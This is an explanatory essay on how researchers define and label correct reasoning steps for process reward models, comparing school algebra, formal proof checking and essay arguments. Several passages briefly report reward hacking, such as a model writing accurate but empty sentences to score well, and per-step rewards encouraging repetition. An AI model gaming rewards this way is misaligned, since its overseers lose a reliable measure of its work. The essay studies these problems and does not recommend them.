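# What counts as a correct reasoning step in essays and debates, compared with mathematics

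## What is a reasoning step, and why must anyone say when one is correct?

A large language model produces text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. On hard problems it usually does better if it writes out some reasoning before it answers. Its developers can then judge the answer or the reasoning that led to it. Judging the reasoning in any detail means dividing it into steps and deciding which of them are correct. Most people would know how to start doing this with school algebra, but with an essay on bus fares or a speech in a debate, it is hard to say exactly what to mark. Researchers who have tried have settled on quite different answers.

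### Marking the answer and marking the steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their method with a short problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A model might call the numerator $x$ and write four lines:

1. $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$
2. $5x = 2(3x-7)$
3. $5x = 6x-14$
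4. $x = 14$

All four lines are right. Suppose instead that the model forgets to double the 7 and writes $5x = 6x-7$ in line 3, which gives $x = 7$ in line 4. Under outcome supervision, which is training or checking based only on the final result, someone compares 7 with 14 and marks the response wrong. The training algorithm may well have all four lines as data, as the definitions in *The Critical Horizon* (2026) show, but it has no labels showing which lines are valid. Under process supervision, someone checks the individual steps and marks line 3 wrong.

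Now suppose the model writes $5x = 6x-7$ and then makes a second mistake, writing $x = 14$. This is the right answer, so outcome supervision marks the solution correct despite both mistakes.

People are slow and expensive markers, so developers usually train another model to stand in for them. An outcome reward model learns to score a whole response. A process reward model learns to score each step, given the prefix, which is the task together with all the steps written so far. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the basic version as

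$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big) \in (0,1)$$

Here $x$ is the task and $s_{1:t}$ are the steps from $s_1$ to $s_t$. The model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, computes a raw number $f_\theta$ from them, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts that number to a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes $r_t$ towards 1 when the label is "correct" and towards 0 when it is "incorrect". The model needs the earlier steps because "$x = 14$" is correct after $5x = 6x-14$ but incorrect after $5x = 6x-7$. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. Four steps at 0.95 give about 0.81, and if one of them falls to 0.1, the product is about 0.09.

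The training labels, not the formula, determine what the score is a probability of. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model on whether the steps so far were correct and another on whether the response eventually reached the right answer. Both models give a probability after every step, so their scores are easy to confuse.

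Developers use such scores to pick the best of many responses, to steer a search, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The evidence is mixed on how much step rewards improve the resulting models.

### Why overseers want judgements of steps

The fraction problem has an answer key, but much of the work people would like to give AI systems does not. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation working on automated literature review, gives examples that include forecasts over several decades, policy decisions and research on AI safety itself, where gathering data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". People can, however, inspect the reasoning as soon as the model has written it.

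People already judge some things by the steps behind them, before they see the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules that went into it. Someone wondering about taking iron supplements can check whether each study was a randomised trial with participants similar to them, without waiting to see what the supplements do. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same organisation, warns that if feedback never addresses the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind a forecast, the forecast may come to look systematic while getting worse in the ways that are hard to measure.

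A right result can also rest on bad reasoning, as with the two slips that cancelled. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They took solutions with the correct final answer and had people look for faulty steps. In the best earlier system, 14.0% of these solutions contained at least one, compared with 3.4% in their own best system. Models that they trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, without human-written solutions to imitate, never got below 12.4%. Comparing final answers is the easy check, and it can't catch these errors. The problem is probably larger in argument. Bad arithmetic is unlikely to produce the right whole number, but a debate motion has only two verdicts, so a hopeless argument will often reach the better one.

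Another reason to say when a step is correct is that a model learns from its marks. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single score for the whole response penalises the correct steps in a failed attempt and reinforces the incorrect steps in a successful one. In the version of the fraction problem that ends in $x = 7$, a single score would penalise lines 1 and 2 along with line 3.

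### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

Some developers have concluded that judging steps is more trouble than it is worth, at least in training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. On reasoning tasks they rewarded correct results that a simple procedure could check, such as a number in a box or a program that passes its tests, along with a required format. In an appendix on unsuccessful attempts they give three reasons for leaving process reward models aside:

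1. "It is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning."
2. It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Models that label steps automatically may not do so well enough, and labelling by hand does not scale.
3. A process reward model that is itself a trained model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model in training finds ways to score well without doing well. Retraining the reward model takes additional resources and complicates the whole procedure.

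Guo and colleagues grant that process reward models are good at reranking finished responses and at helping a guided search, but in their experiments these advantages were small compared with the extra computation the models required during large-scale reinforcement learning. They also say that their setbacks do not imply that the approach cannot produce effective reasoning models. That caveat deserves some weight, because their account is one paragraph of testimony from experienced engineers about a single project, without measurements.

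The worry about reward hacking applies to learned reward models in general, and Guo and colleagues also avoided outcome reward models on reasoning tasks for this reason. Step scores do suffer from it. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) treated each sentence of a small model's reasoning as a step and scored it +1 if it was faithful to the source text and −1 otherwise. The model began writing sentences that were accurate but added no information. The fault lay in the standard, since the automatic checker was only asked to spot unfaithful sentences. The standard didn't require steps to be informative, though anyone would want them to be.

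Doing without step judgements also requires another way to tell good responses from bad. Guo and colleagues had one for mathematics and programming. They say that checking a response against a reference answer works for short, well-defined answers but carries over poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is "inherently more subjective and nuanced". For tasks without a reliable signal, they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning only briefly. So training an essay-writing model on outcomes instead of steps does not avoid the difficulty, because the outcome of an essay is also hard to mark.

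Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that checking final answers is not enough even in mathematics, because a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning and a task like proving a theorem may have no final answer to compare. They trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then grade the whole proof 1, 0.5 or 0. This method checks the reasoning but avoids the objection about fine-grained steps, since nobody has to divide the proof into steps before grading it.

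### Boundaries, standards and judges

The objections about steps themselves involve three problems that people often confuse: where one step ends and the next begins, what makes a step correct, and who can reliably apply that standard. The remark about fine-grained steps concerns boundaries. The next objection begins with correctness but shifts, a sentence later, to annotators and scale. Guo and colleagues do not say what would make a step correct if annotation cost nothing.

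Lightman and colleagues had to deal with each problem separately. To make the boundaries between steps clear, they trained their model to put each step on a new line. To set a standard, they told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify; positive if it also made progress towards the solution; and negative otherwise. Elsewhere, though, the paper uses "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. To make the labels more reliable, they tested candidate labellers on 30 questions and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time.

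Uesato and colleagues also treated each line as one step but used a different standard. Their annotators looked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that expresses incorrect information or that one would have to undo to reach the solution. Suppose the line "2/5 = 4/10" is added to the fraction problem, where it is true but does not help solve it. Under this standard the line is not a mistake, while under the instructions of Lightman and colleagues it is neutral, so two careful people could label it differently without either making an error.

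Even when the step boundaries and the standard are fixed, judges still disagree. Uesato and colleagues tested models on grade-school problems with known answers. Among one model's solutions that reached the right answer, 7.9% had a faulty step if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7% did if one rater was enough. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from carelessness and how much from the vagueness of the word "major".

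In an essay, these problems occur together. For example, a writer might argue, "Fares keep poor residents off the buses, and ridership rose when the next town abolished them, so our city should do the same." A reader could treat this as one step, or as two claims and an inference. After dividing it up, the reader could ask whether the claim about the next town is true, whether it supports the conclusion, or whether a fair-minded opponent would grant it. The reader may still not know enough about transport to answer the question they choose.

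The problems also need different remedies. A rule for dividing text into steps fixes the boundaries but doesn't supply a standard for judging them, and training annotators helps only once there is a standard to teach. If annotators disagree about an essay, any of the three problems could be responsible, and testing for one requires holding the other two fixed. Agreement doesn't prove success either, because raters who marked only for faithfulness to the source could agree perfectly about those accurate, empty sentences.

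### What "step" refers to

A last source of confusion is the word "step", which can mean a move in the argument that the reader sees, a stage in producing the text, or a piece of the model's working. When a model solves the fraction problem in four lines, each line is all three, but in an essay these are different things.

In one sense, a step is a move in the argument of the finished text. The inference from the next town's buses to the city's is such a step, and a reader can assess it without knowing how the essay was written.

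People also use "step" for a stage in producing the text, such as planning, drafting or revising. Reppert and colleagues describe a system that writes long stories by making a plan, generating passages from the plan and the current state of the story, and reranking and editing them. Stages can go well or badly, but "correct" is an odd word for a plan, and a sensible plan can still lead to an essay with a bad inference.

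Finally, a step may be a chunk of the reasoning trace, the sequence of steps a model writes on the way to its answer. Most technical work on step rewards uses the word this way, but the rules for dividing the trace vary. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines a step as a continuous and coherent span of tokens. In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a step is the text between two headings that the model must write, and a trace without headings gets no step reward. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) counts only sentences that draw an inference, carry out a computation or make a substantive claim, which excludes "Let me think about this". Outside mathematics the unit can be larger. For the medical model in *FaithMed* (2026), a step is a thought together with the action that follows it, such as a search for evidence.

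A trace can be very long and contain a lot that never reaches the reader. Guo and colleagues report that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems from 2024, and that it often went back to check or abandon what it had tried. A model preparing the essay on fares might write "suppose that fares make no difference to poor residents" and follow the thought for a while. This is reasonable to explore, and it would be a mistake to mark it wrong just because the same sentence would be false in the essay. A faultless trace also does not guarantee that the essay is sound. Reppert and colleagues note that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, one cannot verify that the answer depended on it.

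The judge of a debate has only the speeches, and the reader of an essay has only the essay, so for them a step has to be a move in the argument. DeepSeek found it hard to define a different kind of step, a chunk of a reasoning trace. A way of defining one kind of step may also work for the other, but that has to be shown case by case.

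## Why is a correct step clear in an equation, and how far does that clarity reach in mathematics?

A pupil who has to solve $3(x-2) = 2x+5$ might write three lines:

1. $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$
2. $x - 6 = 5$
3. $x = 11$

She multiplies out the bracket, subtracts $2x$ from both sides, and adds 6 to both sides. Suppose she forgets to multiply the 2 by 3 and writes $3x - 2 = 2x + 5$ in line 1. She carries on, gets $x - 2 = 5$, and ends with $x = 7$. Anyone who knows how brackets work can see that line 1 is wrong and explain why, without reading to the end or asking what she meant. Putting 7 back into the original equation gives 15 on the left and 19 on the right, which shows that there is a mistake but not where it is.

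Several things make this easy, and since harder material can lack any one of them, it helps to list them separately:

- The language is exact. Two readers can't disagree about what $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$ means.
- Everyone knows the rules in advance. A reader who rejects a line can name the rule it breaks.
- A check needs only the earlier lines. To judge $x - 6 = 5$, one looks at the line above, and it doesn't matter where the solution is heading.
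- Later lines cannot overturn the verdict. Whatever the pupil writes next, $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$ will still follow from the original equation. Logicians call this property monotonicity: extra premises never make a valid deduction invalid.
- Correct steps chain into a correct result. If every line follows from the lines before it, the last line follows from the first.

Most tests of step checking use mathematics. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* that this encourages a deductive view, in which each step should follow from previous steps by explicit inference.

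A solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps, as the two cancelling slips in the fraction problem showed. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked mathematicians to find the earliest error in 3,400 solutions written by language models, chosen so that half had the right final answer. Among those with the right answer, the mathematicians found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% on a harder set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets at the level of mathematical olympiads. Some of this rise may come from counting a missing justification as an error, since harder problems need more justification, but it would be difficult to explain the whole rise that way.

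They also used the chain to check their annotators. If a final answer was wrong and the annotators had found no error, they discarded the solution. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad problems.

### Does a correct step have to be reversible?

Even in school algebra someone has to choose the standard. Take the equation $\sqrt{x} = x - 2$:

1. $x = x^2 - 4x + 4$
2. $x^2 - 5x + 4 = 0$
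3. $(x-1)(x-4) = 0$
4. $x = 1$ or $x = 4$

The value 4 works, since both sides are 2. The value 1 fails, because $\sqrt{1}$ is 1 and $1 - 2$ is $-1$. It isn't obvious which line introduced the false solution.

The problem arises at line 1, where the solver squares both sides. If two numbers are equal, so are their squares, so every solution of the original equation also satisfies line 1. The converse is false, because numbers with opposite signs can have the same square. Line 1 therefore also admits the solutions of $\sqrt{x} = 2 - x$, including $x = 1$. The step is a valid implication but not an equivalence. In the equation that began this section, every line was equivalent to the one before, so the question didn't come up.

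If a step is correct whenever it follows from earlier lines, all four lines are correct. Line 4 is true when read as "if $\sqrt{x} = x-2$, then $x$ is 1 or 4". If a step must also keep the solutions the same, line 1 is wrong, although teachers routinely tell pupils to square both sides of such equations and test each value at the end. On the teachers' view, the fault is leaving out the test, and a marker will have trouble assigning that fault to a particular line.

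Line 4 follows from the equation, which is all that a chain of correct steps guarantees. It can look like a wrong result because the question was to find the values that work, and the steps don't guarantee that line 4 answers that question.

### How a program checks a step

Mathematicians can remove nearly all doubt about a step by writing it for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq that checks proofs in a formal language. The program accepts a step only if the language's fixed definitions and inference rules produce it from the assumptions and results already accepted. Writing out every small move would be tedious, so in Lean a user can call a tactic, a command that searches for the moves needed to get from, say, $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$ to $x - 6 = 5$. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the derivation the tactic finds. A faulty tactic may fail to find a derivation,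 but a sound kernel will reject any false step it produces.

Formal tools can also supply labels for training process reward models. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, explain the idea with a toy problem. We know that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. Does C follow? Suppose a model answers yes and gives two steps:

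1. From "A implies B" and A, infer B.
2. From B and "A implies B", infer C.

To check a step, a program called a solver takes the premises the step uses, adds the opposite of its conclusion, and searches for a way to make them all true together. For step 1, A would have to be true and B false while A implies B. This is impossible, so the step is correct. For step 2, the solver can make B true and C false, so the step is incorrect. C does follow from the facts, and the model's answer is right, but step 2 should have used "B implies C". Under this standard, the premises a step uses have to support its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

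For logic problems, Kamoi and colleagues used a solver called Z3. For grade-school word problems, they used Isabelle, which normally halts at the first error. To label every step, they ran Isabelle once per step, each time replacing the proofs of all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof. Each label therefore assumes that the other steps are right.

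They collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, and trained two small language models on them. They then tested the models on the *ProcessBench* solutions, which are in ordinary mathematical prose. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for the model based on Llama 3.1, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the one based on Qwen 2.5. So some of what the models learned from formal proofs carried over to informal ones. The practical benefit was smaller, with average accuracy rising by only 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points when the models had to pick the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems.

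Isabelle checks each step against a formal translation of the problem, so its labels can't catch errors in the translation. In this project, a small language model wrote the translations. One training example concerns the age of a man called Simon in 2010. The formal version makes him 57 now and gives his age in 2010 as 57 plus $(2010 - 2022 + 2005)$, which adds about 2,000 years. The line that applies this premise is rightly labelled "correct", since it follows from the premise. The first line labelled "incorrect" is the next one, where the model evaluates the bracket as 83. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one, because no proof assistant can.

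Exactness can also go too far. After training, the Llama-based model scored an informal solution for the integer $x$ that satisfies $3/5 < x/7 < 7/9$. The solution multiplied through by 315, divided by 45, and wrote the result as $4.2 < x < 5.44$. The model gave this step 0.68, down from 1.00 before training. Kamoi and colleagues attribute the lower score to the rounding of 5.444… to 5.44, and they consider the model too strict because the rounding does not affect the answer. The new inequality is sound even by strict logic, since $x$ is an integer and no integer lies between 5.44 and 5.444….

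Models write most of their solutions informally, so the whole solution has to be translated before a formal tool can be used on it. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had a language model translate solutions into a simplified formal language that links every conclusion to its premises. A second model then judged each conclusion against those premises, with help from Z3 and an algebra program. In almost all the formal solutions, no conclusion had more than four premises, which fits the idea that a step can be checked without going back over everything.

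Zhou and Zhang report that their system correctly identified whether a solution contained an error in 92.4% to 95.7% of cases, depending on which model wrote the solutions. When they instead had a model translate the solutions into Coq and used Coq to check them, the success rate was only 2.2% to 6.8%. Random guessing would do far better on a yes-or-no question, so presumably most of the translations failed before Coq could check any mathematics. The simplified language avoids this problem, but it leaves the final judgement to a language model, and that judgement is not a proof. On *ProcessBench* the system scored 74.1 out of 100 on average, slightly below the 78.3 scored by a process reward model without formal tools.

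### Gaps in prose proofs

Suppose someone proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing the numbers as $2a+1$ and $2b+1$ and their sum as $2(a+b+1)$. Few people would mark this wrong, though a proof assistant would also need a proof that $a+b+1$ is a whole number and the rules of arithmetic used to rearrange the sum. Longer proofs leave out much more, often with "clearly" or "by a similar argument" in place of the missing steps. If a step with a gap can be correct, we need to explain what makes it correct.

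One answer is that an informal step is correct if a formal proof of it exists, even if nobody has written it. This standard doesn't depend on who is reading, but taken literally it is too lenient. Fermat's last theorem has a proof that mathematicians could in principle write out formally, so the one-line proof "clearly, the theorem holds" would count as correct. We could rule this out by also requiring that a competent reader be able to fill the gap by routine means. But then correctness would depend on the reader, and we would have to say which readers we mean and how much work is routine.

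Another answer is that mathematicians' practice sets the standard, so a gap in a proof is acceptable if the proof's intended readers accept gaps of that kind. This explains why the same line can be fine in a research article and lose marks in a first-year exam. However, whole communities sometimes accept a bad step. When somebody finds the error, we want to say that the step was wrong all along, and it is hard to see how practice alone could have made it wrong while everyone accepted it.

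Philosophers of mathematics have defended versions of both answers. For someone labelling steps, the choice matters most when a step is true but hard to justify, and published labelling instructions differ on how to treat such steps. *VersaPRM* (2025), a project on process reward models for several subjects, requires that a marker be able to verify a good step with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. Under its instructions, a marker labels a step bad if verifying it takes extensive effort.

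In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) expected annotators to put in the effort needed to verify difficult steps. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from three leading models of the time, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. When a proof said that case 2 followed by an argument similar to case 1, the annotators had to check that the assumptions of case 1 held in case 2 and that the argument carried over. If it did, the step was correct. So a true step that takes an hour to verify could be correct under these instructions but bad under the other set. Pandit and colleagues also told annotators to reject an "unfounded logical leap", but left them to decide how large a leap is too large.

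Even with official solutions to refer to, annotators needed an average of 90 minutes to label one solution, or roughly ten minutes per step, and reviewing the labels took another 63 minutes. Zheng and colleagues also provided reference solutions, after finding that people with doctoral-level training hesitated over steps when they weren't sure how to solve the problem. The annotators still often disagreed with one another. The earlier lines of a proof and the known theorems settle in principle whether the next line follows, but the judge of a hard proof may need to understand the problem about as well as someone who could solve it.

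An omitted case, such as the untested value in the square-root example, is even harder to label. Pandit and colleagues recognised that a proof that leaves out a case has no concrete step to mark incorrect, so they told annotators to mark the proof's conclusion instead. If the omission affects an intermediate result, annotators mark the step that states the result and everything that depends on it. In their example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but considers only integers in the positive case. The annotator should mark the conclusion of the positive case incorrect. The proof also leaves out zero, so the conclusion of the whole proof should be marked incorrect too.

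Automated judges miss gaps too. In one solution from the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases and ignored a branch. The human annotators caught both mistakes, but a fairly strong open model accepted both steps. Pandit and colleagues found that, generally, the weaker a judge was, the more it tended to call every step correct. GPT-5 recognised 94% of the correct steps and 79% of the incorrect ones, while GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the correct steps and 14% of the incorrect ones. The process reward model that scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* for finding the first error scored only 37.3 on the same task on this benchmark. Newer models may well do better, but a judge that accepts whatever looks plausible will do worst on gaps, because every sentence in a solution with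 a gap can be true.

### What to do with the steps after a mistake

Suppose the pupil who forgot to multiply the 2 notices that something has gone wrong and carries on:

1. $3x - 2 = 2x + 5$
2. $x - 2 = 5$
3. $x = 7$
4. "Putting 7 back gives 15 = 19, so line 1 must be wrong. It should be $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$."
5. $x = 11$

Line 1 is wrong. Is line 2? It follows perfectly well from line 1, but it is false of the number we're looking for.

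Lightman and colleagues avoided this question by labelling each solution only up to its first incorrect step. This kept labelling costs down and simplified their comparison with outcome supervision. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Zheng and colleagues also asked only for the earliest error. They say correctness after that point becomes "ambiguous or debatable", and give the example of a solution that computes $x = 2$ instead of $x = 3$ and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value.

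Pandit and colleagues did label the steps after a mistake, and they counted a step as incorrect if it relied on a wrong result, even when its own work was correct. In their example, step 1 is $1 + 1 = 3$, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. They mark step 2 incorrect although its arithmetic is fine. They took this rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to get full marks. They report that 42% of steps were incorrect, but this includes steps whose only fault was to rely on an earlier mistake, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those that count only new mistakes.

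Kamoi and colleagues, who use the proof assistant Isabelle, apply nearly the opposite rule. They check each step on the assumption that the others are right, so line 2 is correct. But if a checker may use every earlier line, any statement follows, including $x = 100$. The original equation gives $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$, and the false line 1 gives $3x - 2 = 2x + 5$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $4 = 0$, a contradiction, which implies every statement. Whether a program would find that derivation depends on how it searches. To rule it out, the standard has to restrict a step to the lines it relies on, much as the links between conclusions and premises do in Zhou and Zhang's system.

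*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a compromise. A step that only restates or organises what came before is correct, even if there was an earlier mistake. A step that uses the mistake to get further is incorrect, but its label records the source of the error. For example, if a model wrongly claims to hear a dog bark and later picks an answer on that basis, the later step counts as a propagated error about what is in the recording, not a new error of reasoning. Under this rule, line 2 of the pupil's work would be incorrect, and its label would attribute the error to the expansion of the bracket.

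None of these rules was made with lines 4 and 5 in mind, where the pupil finds her mistake and fixes it. Models that write long reasoning traces do this often. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, criticise methods that treat everything after the first error as invalid. They propose to track whether the derivation as it now stands contains an unresolved error. Each step $t$ has a probability $\alpha_t$ of breaking a valid derivation and a probability $\beta_t$ of repairing an invalid one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the derivation is valid after step $t$, then

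$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1.$$

Suppose the model gives the derivation a 0.1 probability of being valid after line 3, and line 4 has a 0.9 chance of repairing an error and a 0.05 chance of breaking a valid derivation. The new probability is $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.905$. If repair is impossible, every $\beta_t$ is 0 and the formula reduces to the product of the terms $1-\alpha_t$. The score Lightman and colleagues use for a whole solution has the same form, so it cannot rise again after a bad step.

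The rules give these verdicts on the pupil's five lines:

| Line | Earliest error only (Zheng and colleagues) | No credit after an error (Pandit and colleagues) | Other steps assumed right (Kamoi and colleagues) | State of the derivation (Gan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $3x-2=2x+5$ | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | invalid |
| 2. $x-2=5$ | no label | incorrect | correct | invalid |
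| 3. $x=7$ | no label | incorrect | correct | invalid |
| 4. Corrects line 1 | no label | unclear | correct | valid |
| 5. $x=11$ | no label | unclear | correct | valid |

The "unclear" entries are unclear because the corrected equation follows from the original problem, but the pupil found it by testing a wrong value. Pandit and colleagues count a step as incorrect if it is "based in any way on an incorrect past step". However those entries are judged, they would fail the whole solution, since it contains at least one incorrect step.

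No one has made an algebraic error in any of these columns. Someone who wants to know where the pupil went wrong needs only line 1. Someone who wants to rely on line 3 needs to know that it is false, even if the algebra that led to it is correct. If the labels are for training, penalising $x - 2 = 5$ might discourage a correct step. The rule for labelling later steps should therefore depend on what the labels are for. A dataset that labels both new and inherited mistakes "incorrect" loses information that the annotators had.

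Gan and colleagues report that their method beat an established process reward model by 5.6% on average when the scores guided a search, and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that tracking repairs is useful, but perhaps weaker evidence that the model identifies repairs as a mathematician would. The human step labels in their training data stop at the first error, so they include no judgements of repairs. The model must have learned about repairs largely from whether whole solutions were right.

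### Correct steps that get nowhere

A pupil could swap the sides of $3x - 6 = 2x + 5$ back and forth for a page. Every line would be correct, but she would be no closer to the answer. Models do something similar. *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) shows a seven-step solution whose first three steps are logically correct but repeat one another. Rewarding each correct step in training could encourage such repetition, much as the reward for faithful sentences encouraged empty ones.

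Some labelling schemes have a middle category for such steps. *VersaPRM* labels a step "OK" if it is correct but unnecessary or redundant, which includes restatements and remarks like "Good job!" Lightman and colleagues use a neutral label in a similar way, partly to postpone a decision, since it lets them later count neutral steps as either positive or negative. These categories are sensible, but they combine the judgement of whether a step follows with the judgement of whether it helps.

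Even in algebra, judging whether a step helps is different from judging whether it is correct. Multiplying an inequality by 315 looks pointless until the reader sees that it clears the fractions, and a restatement may turn out to be the form that a later step needs. A reader who has seen only the earlier lines is therefore predicting where the solution is going, and a verdict of "useless" may prove wrong once the later lines are read. Helpfulness is also harder to check than correctness because there is no agreed rule for progress, and two good mathematicians might want to take different routes.

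Hu and colleagues merge neighbouring steps into larger ones, give each merged step the label of its last part, and add the merged steps to the training data, without trying to judge usefulness directly. This raised the average accuracy of picking the best of many solutions by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from dealing with redundancy, because they merged steps whether or not the steps were redundant, and merging also gave the model more training examples.

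Merging can also change how steps are labeled. In their seven-step example, step 4 is wrong and gets a negative label, while steps 5 and 6 are correct and get positive ones. When the three are merged, the combined step takes the label of step 6, so it counts as correct even though it contains the mistake.

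## Where does one step end and the next begin?

When Hu and colleagues merge steps 4 to 6 of their seven-step example, a mistake becomes part of a correct step, although not a word of the solution has changed. So a label depends partly on where someone decided to cut. This rarely causes trouble in school algebra, where people write one equation per line, but prose has no such convention. Suppose an essay contains this passage:

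> (1) Fares keep poor residents off the buses. (2) So free buses would carry more people. (3) More people on buses means fewer cars. (4) Some say the money would do more if spent on extra buses. (5) But an extra bus is no use to someone who cannot pay. (6) The city should abolish fares.

Readers can divide the argument into different numbers of steps without misreading it. One who counts sentences will find six, while another might count the case for free buses as one step and the reply to an objection as a second.

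### Lines of text and lines of code

Most projects start a new step at every line break or at some other fixed marker, according to the survey of process reward models by Zheng and colleagues. This rule takes almost no effort to apply, and two people who apply it to the same text will always get the same steps. It works best when the model has learned to put each step on its own line, as Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to do for mathematics solutions. Without that training, a line break may reflect layout more than reasoning.

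Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, used line breaks to separate steps in mathematics, code, general knowledge, instruction following and logic. They scored each step with signals from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends every token through a few of its many sub-networks, and then trained a process reward model to predict those scores. One of their examples adds up the legs of two dogs and a chicken, and it treats the line "Let's count the legs:" as a step. Of the four lines they print, that one scores highest, at 1.000, and the line that correctly gives the chicken two legs scores lowest, at −0.145. The scores measure the model's confidence, so a low score doesn't mean that the arithmetic is wrong. But it is hard to say what "Let's count the legs:" could be right or wrong about.

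In another example, about a cat called Tom, the model writes that in "Step 1" it will identify the logical rule, then states the rule on the next line. It does the same with "Step 2", so dividing the text at line breaks gives four steps instead of the two the model labelled.

The scores were useful even with such rough boundaries. Deng and colleagues had several models rewrite their answers from the lowest-scoring step onwards, and a Llama model's average result on six benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 58.9%. They didn't try any other way of dividing the text, so we can't tell how much the stray announcements hurt the results.

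Splitting text into steps at line breaks works less well for essays. The bus passage counts as one step because it is a single paragraph, but it would count as six if the writer had set it as a list, even though the argument would be the same.

The survey argues that lines are a poor guide to the logic of code, because code is nested. A line such as `if fare > 0:` is incomplete without the indented lines beneath it. A reward model that has to score the code at that point may mark down a good fragment because it is unfinished. Scoring whole functions avoids this problem, but a function may run to dozens of lines, and a single label for all of them gives little information about where a mistake is. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the field has no principled way to determine where a "logical thought" begins and ends.

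They also argue that process reward models carry over to new tasks less easily than outcome reward models, partly because developers often have to redefine the size of a step for each domain. A step in a derivation, for example, is very unlike a step in the execution of a program. The claim is plausible, but they offer no experiment that tests it, and some of the results from Deng and colleagues suggest otherwise. Deng and colleagues used only line breaks to separate steps and trained reward models for four tasks, each time leaving out the training data for the task they would test. Guidance from these models still improved results in all 12 combinations of task and model, by 1.98 points on average. So one crude rule can be of some use in several domains. However, none of the tasks was an essay or a debate, and the results don't show that line breaks are close to the best rule.

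### Cuts that ignore the meaning

Perhaps the boundaries don't need to make sense at all. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, allow any run of consecutive tokens to be a step. Their system, OmegaPRM, looks for the first error in a solution by repeated halving:

1. Cut the solution in the middle, wherever that falls.
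2. Have a model finish the solution from that point eight times.
3. If any of the eight attempts reaches the known answer, count the first half as correct and look for the error in the second half. If none does, look in the first half.
4. Halve the chosen part in the same way, and stop when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution.

If a solution has 16 pieces, this takes about four rounds, or 32 attempts. Testing the end of every piece would take 128.

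In the bus passage, the midpoint by word count comes after "Some say the money". Nobody would choose to end a step there. But the method asks only whether a model can still succeed from that point, and a model can pick up a sentence halfway through as easily as at the start. (It couldn't actually run on this passage, since there is no known answer for the attempts to reach.)

Luo and colleagues noticed that many steps were not very coherent in an earlier dataset that divided solutions by fixed rules. They hypothesise that a process reward model can be trained without dividing solutions according to meaning. When they used their reward model to weight a vote among 64 solutions, a Gemini model solved 69.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 67.6% using a reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues and 67.2% using an unweighted vote.

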